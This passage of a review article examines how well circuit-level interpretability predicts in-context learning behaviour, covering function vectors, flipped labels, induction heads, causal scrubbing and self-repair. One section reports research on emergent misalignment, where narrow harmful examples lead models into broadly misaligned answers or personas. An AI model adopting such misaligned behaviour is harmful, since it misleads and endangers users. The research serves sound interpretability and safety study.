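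Each task had eight prompt wordings, such as "The capital of X is" and "capital(X) =". To extract a vector, Nadaf averaged the residual stream at the last token over 15 prompts with five examples each, then subtracted the average over the same 15 queries without examples. This method uses the whole residual stream, so it doesn't require finding the function-vector heads. Nadaf then added the vector, at various strengths and layers, to prompts without examples.

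| Task | Forecast | Mean of six models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.45–0.60 | 0.81 | 0.74–0.88 |
| Synonym | 0.20–0.40 | 0.43 | 0.14–0.68 |
| Category ("dog" to "animal") | 0.25–0.45 | 0.51 | 0.09–0.90 |
| Capital of a country | 0.40–0.65 | 0.67 | 0.24–0.98 |
| English to Spanish | 0.25–0.50 | 0.86 | 0.80–0.91 |
| Colour of an object | 0.30–0.55 | 0.57 | 0.36–0.72 |
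| Past tense | 0.35–0.55 | 0.91 | 0.82–0.98 |
| Plural | 0.30–0.50 | 0.96 | 0.85–1.00 |
| Capitalisation | 0.00–0.05 | 0.47 | 0.03–0.87 |
| First letter | 0.05–0.20 | 0.63 | 0.36–0.78 |
| Word spelled backwards | 0.00–0.08 | 0.13 | 0.03–0.39 |
| Reversing the sentiment | 0.00–0.05 | 0.11 | 0.05–0.20 |

Nadaf counts six of the 12 forecasts as wrong and six as partly right or close. Judged only by whether the range contained the mean, all 12 failed because they were too low. Of the 72 results for individual models, 12 fell inside the forecast range, 4 below it and 56 above it.

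Some of this bias comes from the scoring. Nadaf reports the best accuracy over all layers and strengths, and choosing the best of many settings after seeing the scores raises the figures. That might explain the near misses, such as capitals, but it can hardly explain a result of 0.47 for capitalisation when the forecast was at most 0.05. An earlier study by Nadaf found that vectors worked well on only one of three tasks in a single model, which may have encouraged low expectations.

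The forecasts were better at ranking the tasks, with a rank correlation of about 0.74 between the midpoints of the ranges and the mean results. But a simple measurement, accuracy with neither examples nor a vector, also correlated with steering accuracy, at between 0.73 and 0.87 within each model. Nadaf concludes that the vectors redirect abilities the model already has.

Nadaf based the forecast ranges on a classification of tasks rather than a traced circuit. The categories were retrieving word associations, retrieving facts, changing a word's grammatical form, manipulating characters, and rewriting meaning. Nadaf assumed that character tasks need step-by-step procedures, which a vector would not supply. When vectors worked for capitalisation and first-letter tasks, Nadaf offered the post-hoc explanation that models may have learned these operations as patterns over tokens. None of the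 forecasts depended on what any particular head does, so their failure is evidence against the classification but little evidence about the accuracy of any circuit.

Registering the ranges was still useful. They show that the forecaster underestimated the method by a wide margin on the past tense, where it scored 0.91. Without the ranges, that score could easily have been taken as confirmation that vectors work on grammatical tasks.

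The larger experiment also contradicted a pattern from Nadaf's earlier study. In that study, a vector from one prompt wording worked worse on another wording when the two wordings' vectors were closer in direction (r = −0.57). With 12 tasks, the correlation was between −0.20 and 0.13, depending on the model. After accounting for the task, the similarity of the vectors explained at most another 1.1 per cent of the variance in how well they worked on other wordings. A vector's success on its own wording predicted its success on others far better, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.93.

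### Steering where the logit lens finds no answer

Nadaf also expected the logit lens, a common interpretability tool, to explain when steering fails. After its last layer, a model converts the residual stream into token probabilities with a fixed step. The logit lens applies that step to earlier layers, which gives an idea of what the model would output if it stopped there. Nadaf applied it to prompts with no examples and no vector. He counted the lens as successful if, at its best layer, the right token was among the ten most probable for more than 10 per cent of queries, and steering as successful if its accuracy exceeded 10 per cent.

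Nadaf states the expectation in two ways that don't quite agree. One is that the lens would fail wherever steering fails, and the other is that in many cases the lens could read the answer even though steering failed. On either version, steering should rarely succeed where the lens can't read the answer, because the information would not be there to use.

Instead, steering passed in 10 of the 11 combinations of task and model where the lens failed, out of 72 combinations in total. (This count uses the best wording for each task. With the average over all eight wordings, it is 9 of 11.) In the base Llama model, steering produced the right capital 88 per cent of the time, while the lens found it in at most 5.6 per cent of cases. The lens passed and steering failed in only three combinations.

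The expectation was questionable from the start, because at the last layer the lens gives the model's own next-token prediction. A low reading on an unsteered prompt therefore shows that the model was not about to give the answer, but it may still have had the information. Nadaf checked this by training small neural networks to read the answers from the residual stream, with a control to make sure that the networks were not just learning which answers were common. The networks recovered the answer in 5 of the 10 cases. In the other five, steering worked even though none of the networks could recover the answer.

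The scoring rules may also account for part of the gap. Steering counted as correct if the right word appeared anywhere in the next few tokens, usually five, whereas the lens reading counted only if the right word was the next token. For capitals in the base Llama model, the lens reading stayed below 8 per cent even after steering. If that figure includes the last layer, as the unsteered readings do, the model must usually have begun its answer with some other token, or with a variant of the right one that the lens scoring did not count. The lens would then have missed right answers that the model was giving. Scoring both methods on the same token would show how much of the gap remains.

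In Mistral, by contrast, steering often made the answer readable with the lens. For object colours in the instruction-tuned version, the lens reading rose from about 1 to 92 per cent. Nadaf infers that the vectors write the answer into the stream in Mistral but redirect later computation in Llama and Gemma. The difference in readings is large, but this explanation is a conjecture, and nobody had predicted that the model families would differ in this way.

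### Variation between models

Most early results came from a few models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested function vectors and task vectors on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It used 11 tasks, including antonyms, past tenses, capitals and translation, and compared each vector's accuracy with that of ordinary five-example prompting. The table shows the percentage of model-task combinations in which the vector recovered at least a given share of that accuracy.

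| Method | Half | Three quarters | 90 per cent | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47 | 37 | 20 | 12 |
| Function vector, best settings found | 76 | 68 | 52 | 28 |
| Task vector | 69 | 54 | 35 | 16 |

Even these figures are inflated, because Da Silva and colleagues chose the best layer for each combination after seeing the scores. With default settings, the function vector recovered less than half of the accuracy in most combinations. The best results came from adjusting the vector's strength and the number of heads that contributed to it, and the values that worked differed from model to model.

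The number of heads matters because function vectors rest on the idea that a few heads carry the task information. In one version of Mistral-7B, the vector for capitals became effective only once it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of all the heads in the model. Yin and Steinhardt counted the top 2 per cent of heads as function-vector heads, which would be about 20 in a model of that size. A forecast based on such a small set would have been wrong here. Nadaf's vectors, which did not depend on selecting heads, also did worst on capitals in Mistral, scoring 0.24 and 0.27. But prompts with five examples scored only 0.18 and 0.10 there, so the wording of the prompts may explain the low scores.

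Results also depended on the task. Translation into English often worked with few heads, while translation from English into other languages did better with 64 or 128. Instruction tuning and similar later training improved function vectors on average but made task vectors less effective, although the two methods are supposed to capture much the same thing. Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters, which is the most encouraging result for larger models.

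Averages can also hide failures on individual prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a 2026 paper on steering in general, cites evidence that vectors with a positive average effect often have no effect on some inputs and the opposite of the intended effect on others.

Da Silva and colleagues looked for model properties that might explain the differences. They found no clear pattern in the number of layers or heads, vocabulary size, residual stream size, type of attention, activation function or context length. They suspect that the amount and quality of training data play a part, but they could not test this because the models differed in both training data and training methods.

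## Wrong, flipped and harmful examples in larger models

Users can change a model's behaviour without access to its activations by putting mislabelled or harmful examples in the prompt. If the model then repeats the mistakes, copying is the most obvious explanation. These prompts are therefore a practical way to test whether people who knew about the circuits predicted what larger models would do.

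### What copying implies for a mislabelled prompt

Suppose a prompt contains film reviews with swapped labels, so that "a dull, lifeless film" has the label "positive" and "a joy from start to finish" has the label "negative". The last line is another bad review, followed by an arrow. A strictly literal induction head attends to the labels that followed earlier arrows, and since both labels appear there equally often, it favours neither. A head with the looser matching of the 2022 hypothesis attends to labels that followed similar reviews, so it promotes "positive", the wrong answer.

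The model also knows what "positive" and "negative" mean, which pulls it towards the right answer. If the two influences simply add up, then

log-odds of the true label = P + (1 − 2f) R

where the log-odds are the logarithm of the true label's probability divided by the other label's. P is the pull of the labels' meaning, R is the pull of the examples when all their labels are right, and f is the share of examples with the wrong label. Random labels make f about one half, so the examples cancel out and leave P. Flipping every label leaves P − R. If P is 2 and R is 1, the true label gets a probability of 95 per cent with correct labels, 88 with random ones and 73 with flipped ones. If R is 3, the figures are 99, 88 and 27.

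Copying therefore implies that wrong labels should hurt performance, and that flipped labels should hurt it more than random ones. But a forecaster can't use copying alone to predict whether a model will follow flipped labels, because that depends on the relative sizes of P and R, and the circuit's wiring doesn't determine either size.

### Random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the labels in 16-example prompts with random ones. They tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, each with two scoring methods, on up to 26 datasets. Performance dropped by no more than about 5 points, and the average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple-choice tasks. Even prompts in which every label was wrong usually worked much better than no examples, although GPT-J lost nearly 10 per cent in classification.

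They measured only behaviour. The induction circuit was published in 2021, but someone who thought that few-shot learning was mainly label copying would have forecast a much larger drop. The equation allows a small drop if P is large, but that explanation is post hoc. The labels did matter in another way, because the model could use them to identify the possible answers. In models that predict the label directly, performance was 5 to 16 points lower with random English words than with random labels from the real set.

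The result now looks less general. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, measured probabilities as well as accuracy and used as many examples as would fit in the prompt. Random labels nearly always made predictions worse when the model could do the task at all. In LLaMA-2-70B, their largest model, this happened on all nine tasks. They point out that the earlier study stopped at 16 examples and included only one model with more than 20 billion parameters. This correction also came from studying models' behaviour, without using circuit analysis.

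Giving every example the same label lowers accuracy far more. For *In-Context Fixation* (2026), Liu gave models eight examples, all labelled "cat", then asked about a description of a dog. Accuracy was 12 per cent or less in six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, compared with 51 to 86 per cent when the labels were balanced. Copying does imply a drop, since "cat" is the only label available to copy. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell from 42 per cent with seven "cat" labels and one "dog" label to zero with eight "cat" labels, perhaps because a matching head can still use a single "dog" label.

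Liu argues that copying a single token cannot explain the effect. When the examples used five different nonsense labels, the models gave those five between 42 and 67 per cent of the probability and "dog" less than 0.2 per cent. This rules out a head that copies only one label, but not a head that attends to all the labels, which will promote all of them. Here too, Liu observed the behaviour before locating it in the model's components. In Pythia-1B, transplanting the attention output of three layers from a balanced prompt restored 98.4 per cent of the lost probability.

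### Flipped labels and model size

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues systematically flipped the labels in prompts with 16 examples per label. They scored answers against the true labels, so a model that follows the flipped examples scores below 50 per cent. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 per cent with correct labels to 22.5 per cent with flipped ones. Small models' answers barely changed, and no GPT-3 model scored clearly below chance.

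This finding also came from studying behaviour. Copying implied that models would tend to follow flipped labels, but not that the tendency would depend on size. If anything, the 2022 hypothesis suggested that it would not, because token-loss difference hardly varies with model size. A forecaster who relied on that measure would have expected small models to follow flipped labels about as readily as large ones.

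Whether a model follows flipped labels depends on its training as well as its size. Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which trains a model on tasks phrased as instructions, made models less likely to follow them. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that training on arbitrary labels restored the ability to do so. For *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), Krishna Kumar gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct eight film reviews as examples. Its accuracy was 92.5 per cent with correct labels and 47.4 per cent with flipped ones, so the model followed the flipped labels only about half the time.

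*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that models with only 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters learned flipped labels on some tasks. One of them, a Mamba-2 model, has no attention, so an induction head cannot explain its result.

### Late heads that copy false labels

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, looked inside the model for the reason wrong labels can lower accuracy. Using the logit lens, they found that GPT-J performed about equally well with right and wrong labels up to roughly layer 13, after which its performance on the two diverged. Zeroing the layers after the sixteenth raised accuracy on prompts with consistently wrong labels from 37.4 to 47.7 per cent and lowered it by only 1.5 points on prompts with correct labels. Zeroing just the attention heads in those layers worked equally well. In the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX,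 however, removing late layers raised accuracy by less than a point, which is within the margin of error.

The induction-head hypothesis then suggested what to look for: late heads that attend to the labels of examples in the same class as the query and promote those labels, even if they are false. Halawi and colleagues scored each head by

score = attention to labels of same-class examples − attention to other labels / (number of labels − 1)

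With three possible labels, a head that puts a total of 0.6 of its attention on the labels of same-class examples and a total of 0.2 on the labels of other examples scores 0.6 − 0.2/2 = 0.5.

The five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J were chosen using an artificial task about plants, sports and animals. Disabling them on 14 other datasets reduced the accuracy gap between prompts with correct labels and prompts with wrong ones by 38.9 per cent on average, while disabling random heads barely reduced it. When only half of the labels were wrong, the average reduction was 15 per cent.

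Here too, researchers observed the behaviour first, but they then used the circuit hypothesis to decide which attention pattern to look for. Heads chosen on one task had the expected effect on others, which counts as an advance prediction of the effect's direction. Most of the gap remained, and the hypothesis did not predict how much would.

More recent work has found similar heads in newer models. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that masking a few of them improved performance with corrupted examples by up to a relative 11.12 per cent. But a head that copies an unexpected label is harmful only when the label is wrong. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* warns that disabling such heads may also remove useful abilities, since related heads help with a cipher and with addition in base 8.

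### Forecasts written down in advance

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, wrote down some of their predictions about flipped labels before collecting the data. They had traced a circuit for labelling sentences in three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Heads in the middle layers write the class of each sentence into the residual stream at the label that follows it. At the query, "reader" heads find the labels with a matching class and copy them, much as in the looser version of induction. Other heads, called brakes, work against particular labels. An internal signal that some label has occurred more than once makes the reader heads more active.

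They then examined four sizes of Qwen3 and measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the label that fits the examples minus that of the other label. Half the sum of the margins with ordinary and flipped labels gives the influence of the examples, and half the difference gives the influence of the words' meaning. All figures are in nats.

| | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
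|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin, ordinary labels | 2.18 | 3.30 | 5.40 | 6.74 |
| Margin, flipped labels | −0.03 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| Pull of the examples (R) | 1.07 | 1.72 | 2.87 | 3.90 |
| Pull of the words' meaning (P) | 1.10 | 1.58 | 2.52 | 2.85 |

Both influences grow with model size, but that of the examples grows more. When the labels are flipped, the smallest model favours neither label, while the largest favours the flipped one by nearly three to one. Gao and Gao calculate R and P from the two margins, so the table describes the balance between the two influences but can't show that they add.

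Their forecasts had mixed success:

| Forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| Removing some late heads helps with flipped labels | It did, by 0.4 nats in two models |
| The flipped-label margin is negative at 1.7 billion parameters | 0.14, not clearly different from zero |
| With the invented labels "zorp" and "quil", the margin at 0.6 billion is below 0.3 | 0.62 |
| The combined effect of the brakes grows at every size | It grew up to 4 billion, then shrank |
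| Adding the repeated-label signal at normal strength has a clear effect at every size | Not at 4 billion |
| Instruction tuning strengthens only the pull of meaning | Both pulls grew about 2.5 times |
| At most ten further heads in the last layers matter when labels are real words | 37 did |

Gao and Gao also correctly predicted steady trends with model size for flipped labels, but this is only weak evidence for the circuit because the size effect had been publicly known since 2023. Their predictions about the heads themselves were riskier, and most were wrong. They report these errors openly, which makes the study more useful than many with more accurate predictions.

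In a post hoc analysis, the combined effect of the components that suppress the words' meaning rose in step with the flipped-label margin at all four sizes. This may explain the size effect. But with only four sizes and many quantities to compare, at least one was likely to match closely by chance, so the explanation needs to be tested on another model family.

They had more success with a prediction about attention. They fitted constants for each reader on prompts with twelve examples, then predicted how much attention it would give to matching labels when each class had only one example. The median error was 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama. With 18 examples the errors rose to 0.15 and 0.13, which they count as a failure. Each head seems to give matching labels a roughly fixed amount of attention, which is divided among them when there are more examples, though they cannot yet explain why.

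### Answer letters in a 70-billion-parameter model

The most detailed circuit study of a much larger model is *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023). It examines how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, picks the letter that matches the right answer to a multiple-choice question. The prompts contained no solved examples, so the study covers how the model uses options listed in the prompt, not few-shot learning. Only the 70-billion-parameter model in this family could match answers to letters. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 26 per cent on the MMLU exam when it had to give a letter, about the same as guessing.

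Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads. Lieberum and colleagues found 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) that supplied 80 per cent of the direct positive contribution to the correct answer's letter. Replacing the outputs of all 45 with those from a question with a different answer moved most of the model's prediction to that answer's letter. One group, the "correct letter" heads, attends from the end of the prompt to the letter of the correct option and copies it. Earlier heads gather information from the text of that option, which determines the letter that the "correct letter" heads copy.

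The heads attended to the letters rather than the text of the options, so a forecast based on knowledge of induction heads would have been wrong. As Lieberum and colleagues note, one might have expected the model to copy each letter forward onto the text of its option, as an induction circuit does with the previous token, then attend to the right text and read off the letter.

The researchers next studied which features the correct letter heads use to distinguish the options. The queries and keys involved fit into three dimensions with no loss of performance, and the researchers guessed that these dimensions encode "the Nth item in a list". If so, the heads should work equally well with other labels. Changing the punctuation between options or removing the introduction made little difference. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the same analysis recovered only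 a third to a half of the loss. With the numbers 1 to 4, the model did the task badly and these heads seemed to contribute nothing.

The guess was an advance prediction about new prompts, and it was partly right. The heads use something like list position, but also something specific to the letters A to D. The three-dimensional description worked perfectly on the ordinary exam, so a forecaster who had seen only that exam would have had good reason to expect the general rule to hold.

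### Narrow harmful examples

In October 2025 Afonin and colleagues reported that harmful examples on one narrow subject, given only in the prompt, can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Others had already seen this effect, known as emergent misalignment, after fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights.

The effect can depend heavily on how the examples are presented. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, gave a Gemini model eight pieces of bad advice, either as an assistant's earlier answers or as documents to consult, then asked it 64 broader questions. The rate of misaligned answers was 30 to 32 percentage points higher when the advice appeared as an assistant's answers than when it appeared in documents, where the rate was below 1 per cent. Asking the model to continue in the style of the documents raised the document rate to 68 per cent.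 Several other frontier models showed no difference between the two presentations.

Simple copying doesn't predict that the effect would be so broad or that it would depend on presentation, because the answers to the new questions do not appear in the prompt and the harmful text was the same in both conditions. Function vectors could fit the result more easily, since a vector might encode a manner of answering as well as a task. But this account is easy to propose once the result is known, and it doesn't explain why some models are unaffected.

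One search of arXiv for circuit accounts of the effect found only work published after its discovery, most of it on fine-tuned models. For example, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares three fine-tuned versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and finds that three of the five highest-ranked heads are in the same places in all three versions. The search did not cover developers' system cards or interpretability reports, so it cannot settle whether a developer had made such a forecast.

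According to Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, the leading internal explanation of emergent misalignment is that models acquire activation directions representing types of character in pretraining, and fine-tuning on harmful data amplifies them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this explanation. In a 14-billion-parameter model, removing a small set of such directions throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero. This is strong causal evidence about what the model represents, but it doesn't identify the attention heads that activate those directions in response to a prompt.

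### Predicting the tipping point without a circuit

A formula first published in November 2025 does predict how many examples it takes to tip a model into a persona. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave models up to 128 yes-or-no questions with answers that fitted a particular character, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. They also steered the models towards or away from that character. Their formula combines the two influences:

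log-odds of an answer in character = a m + b + γ N^(1−α)

N is the number of examples and m is the strength of steering. The constant b is the model's initial inclination, a is the effect of steering, and γ is the weight of the examples. The exponent contains α because each additional example has less effect than the one before. The formula closely resembles the one that Wurgaft and colleagues used for small transformers, with examples in place of training steps.

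The model tips when the log-odds reach zero, which gives

N* = (−(a m + b) / γ)^(1/(1−α))

Suppose b is −4, a and γ are 1, and α is 0.5. Without steering, the model tips after 4² = 16 examples. Steering towards the persona with strength 1 lowers this number to 3² = 9, and steering away from it with the same strength raises it to 5² = 25.

Predicted and observed tipping points correlated at r = 0.97. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the constants at some steering strengths and tested the formula at others, so this counts as a forecast. The formula also worked for sentiment labels with permuted meanings, one of the cases that copying was supposed to explain.

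The only thing the theory uses from inside the model is the steering vector, which is the average activation on one set of prompts minus the average on a contrasting set. It doesn't use attention patterns or require finding an attention head. The theory assumes that a persona corresponds to a direction in the activations, so that steering adds a constant amount to the log-odds. Without steering, m is zero and the remaining constants can be estimated from the model's answers alone.

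Someone has to observe the behaviour first, because the constants are specific to one persona in one model and the theory includes no way to calculate them for a new persona or model. A circuit account might eventually supply γ or α, but Bigelow and colleagues leave open how models carry out the updating. Very strong steering breaks the pattern, and steering had no clear effect in one small model, phi-4-mini-instruct. Their three main models have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and they leave larger ones to future work.

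## How much of the behaviour a circuit description accounts for

Unlike the tipping-point formula, which gives numbers without identifying any attention heads, most circuit studies identify the heads involved in a behaviour but don't establish how much of it the described mechanism would produce. For example, researchers can correctly conclude that two induction heads help a model repeat a surname without knowing whether matching and copying explain a tenth of the effect or nearly all of it. Disabling the heads doesn't show how much the mechanism explains, because it removes everything they do, including anything the description leaves out.

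If disabling the two heads raises the loss by 0.05 nats, that figure measures the heads' contribution. To measure how much of that contribution the *description* accounts for, researchers have to keep only what the description includes, scramble the rest, and see how much of the 0.05-nat benefit remains.

### Causal scrubbing

Researchers at Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety organisation, developed a method for this in 2022 called causal scrubbing. It has four steps:

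1. Split the model's computation into parts, such as a head's queries, keys and values, and write down which information each part uses according to the hypothesis.
2. Pair each test text with another text chosen at random.
3. Run the model on the test text, but wherever the hypothesis calls an input irrelevant, substitute the activations from the other text.
4. Measure the loss. If the hypothesis is right, the substitutions should do no harm.

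They tried it on a two-layer model with eight heads per layer, no MLP layers and two apparent induction heads. They tested only positions where the current token was one after which induction tends to be useful. The model's loss there was 0.160. When they replaced the whole output of the induction heads with output from the other text, it rose to 0.213, which left a difference of 0.053 to account for:

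share recovered = (0.213 − loss after scrubbing) / 0.053

The first hypothesis was the simple circuit from the "Mrs Dursley" example, in which the queries and the copied content come only from the token's own encoding and the keys come only from the previous-token head. It recovered 35 per cent, equivalent to a loss of about 0.194. The researchers then revised the hypothesis several times. The table gives the percentage recovered when they scrubbed the inputs to one of the three parts of the induction heads, or to all three at once.

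| Hypothesis, each adding to the one above | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple circuit | 51 | 79 | 90 | 35 |
| Average effect of all first-layer heads | 76 | 86 | 97 | 62 |
| Queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87 | 91 | 97 | 76 |
| Some first-layer heads attend to copies of the current token | 97 | 91 | 97 | 86 |
| Exceptions in the previous-token head | 97 | 94 | 97 | 89 |

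The first revision accounts for first-layer heads other than the previous-token head, which also change a token's encoding in a regular way that the induction heads can rely on. The second lets the induction heads match on more than one token, so that a repeated pair can count for more than a repeated single token. The third covers three first-layer heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token. Because the copies have the same encoding, these heads' output is much the same as if they attended only to the current token. The last covers places where the previous-token head attends elsewhere, such as after "a" or a quotation mark.

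In every row, the joint figure is within two points of the product of the three separate figures. For the simple circuit, that product is 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 = 0.36. Errors in the parts therefore seem to compound, so a description whose three parts are each 90 per cent right would account for only about 73 per cent of the effect.

The simple circuit was nearly right about what the heads copy but much less accurate about what determines where they attend. The 89 per cent figure is post hoc, because the researchers used each score to guide the next revision. The share recovered was also lower when they included all tokens. A vaguer hypothesis, which left several first-layer heads unscrubbed and made fewer claims about what they do, recovered more, at 91 per cent.

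The team also described the test of the simple circuit to some of the researchers behind the 2022 induction-head paper and asked them to guess what share the circuit would recover. Their guesses were roughly right. These are rare numerical forecasts about a circuit, but they must have come from experience with such models rather than from the description of the circuit, which taken literally implies 100 per cent.

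### Proving a model's accuracy from its mechanism

Causal scrubbing measures how a model behaves on average when random activations replace the parts that a hypothesis leaves out. A stricter test finds the minimum accuracy the model must still have if those parts take the most damaging values possible. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved such minimums mathematically in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*.

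The transformers had one layer, one head, no MLP and about 8,300 parameters. Each read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and had to output the largest. The 151 trained copies were right 99.92 per cent of the time on average. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. On average, its attention to a number grows 3.4-fold each time that number increases by 1. Given 12, 40, 38 and 7, it would put about 12 times as much weight on 40 as on 38, giving 40 about 92 per cent of the total, and output 40.

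Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that used different amounts of this understanding. Three of them show the trade-off:

| Proof | Accuracy guaranteed | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million possible inputs | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Separate the head's attention from its copying, and check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
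| Also use the fact that attention depends mainly on the size of the number | 70.2% | 2 million |

A proof that runs the network on every input requires no understanding of its mechanism. Knowing the mechanism allows a far shorter proof, but the guarantee is weaker because the proof has to assume the worst about everything the description simplifies away. Among the shorter proofs, the guarantee was tighter for networks that fitted the simplified description better. *Evaluating Explanations* recommends such proofs for grading mechanistic explanations, since a good explanation should give a tight guarantee from a short proof.

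Small errors are the main obstacle to scaling this up. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. The error was small when Gross and colleagues simplified the product of these matrices. But when they simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. The errors mostly don't accumulate in the real network, but there may be no short explanation of why. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could settle for estimates of typical behaviour instead of worst-case guarantees.

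### Estimates from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the work on proofs, has pursued such estimates. In January 2026 it released *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks, with a demanding definition of an explanation as an estimate of a network's accuracy deduced from its structure rather than from its results on examples. In practice, ARC judges an estimate by whether it comes at least as close to the true accuracy as random testing does with the same amount of computation.

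The smallest network that ARC works through has ten parameters and finds the position of the smaller of two numbers. Its output depends on a weighted difference between the numbers. In the cases that matter, the two weights are equal to within about one part in 2^11, so the network is wrong only when the numbers are almost the same. The geometry gives an error rate of about 1 in 2π × 2^11, or 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate this precisely by random testing would have taken tens of thousands of trials.

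ARC believes that it more or less fully understands a 32-parameter network that finds the second-largest of three numbers. It does not understand as fully a 432-parameter network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3 per cent accuracy. The researchers worked out roughly what 5 of its 16 neurons do. One, for example, tracks the largest number seen so far, excluding the most recent one. They used the idea to build a larger network by hand that is right 99 per cent of the time. But most of the other 11 neurons in the original network have denser connections, and the researchers can't derive its 95.3 per cent accuracy from what they know.

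At ARC, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) tested much larger networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Their main test networks had four hidden layers of 256 neurons, or about 328,000 weights. They calculated the averages of the activations, how the activations vary together, and sometimes finer statistics, layer by layer, instead of running inputs through the network. In some cases this beat random sampling by a factor of more than 100. But the networks were untrained, with random weights, so there was no learned mechanism to explain. The result is encouraging because it shows that typical-case estimates can avoid the rapid growth of worst-case errors, but it is not yet a method for circuits.

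### When removing either head changes nothing

In language models, researchers mostly rely on ablation, and its numbers can be misleading even when the measurements are perfect. Suppose that heads A and B each write one unit of support for the right answer, and a later layer passes on at most one unit:

support = min(1, A + B)

By contrast, when two heads work in sequence, such as a previous-token head and the induction head that depends on it, the circuit fails if either is missing, so support = A × B.

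| Heads removed | Support from redundant heads | Support from heads in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

When heads are tested one at a time, each redundant head appears to contribute nothing, although together they provide all the support. Each head in the sequence appears to contribute 100 per cent, for a total of 200 per cent. Neither pair of scores can therefore be read as shares of the behaviour. Every row of the table can be predicted from the wiring, but the single-head results are not enough to predict what happens when both heads are missing.

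Testing pairs would reveal this redundancy, but a model with 144 heads has 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Under causal scrubbing, a hypothesis that leaves out A would get a perfect score, and so would one that leaves out B, although they describe different circuits. A perfect score shows that a description is sufficient, but not that it is complete or the only sufficient one.

### Self-repair

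The redundant heads in this example do the same thing whether or not the other is present. In real models, later components also change their output when a head is missing. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured this in seven models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-7B, by replacing the output of one head at a time with its output on unrelated text.

They compared the result with the head's direct effect, which is how much its output adds by itself to the logit of the correct next token. A logit is a score that the model converts into a probability. If nothing later in the model responded, removing the head would lower the logit by exactly the direct effect. The difference is

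self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2 because self-repair makes up the other 0.3. The ablation therefore shows less than half of the head's direct effect.

Some of this happens without any other head or neuron changing its output. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number S that reflects its overall size. Removing a head that points in the same direction as the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller, so dividing by the new size S′ makes everything that remains count for more:

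change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the logit was 15 and S/S′ is 1.02, removing a direct effect of 0.5 changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2 per cent change in scale hides more than half of the effect. Rushing and Nanda suggest that this rescaling possibly accounts for 30 per cent of self-repair. The rescaling also depends on the ablation method. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it had the largest direct effect, the stream shrank in 91 per cent of cases when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, and in every case when they replaced it with zeros.

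Another part comes from MLP neurons that normally cancel some of a head's output and stop doing so when the head is gone. Different neurons do this on different prompts.

Self-repair is hard to correct for because it varies widely between heads and between tokens. Sometimes there is hardly any, and sometimes the model overcorrects and predicts the next token better without the head. No general rule such as "late heads are 70 per cent repaired" fits Rushing and Nanda's data. They also measured one head at a time, so their measurements can't be used to adjust the results of studies that disabled many induction or function-vector heads at once.

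### Does each task have its own circuit?

Researchers usually check a circuit by showing that removing it harms performance more than removing random components, but this doesn't show that the circuit is specific to the task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether circuits are task-specific in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They used six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, identifying a person in a sentence and answering science questions.

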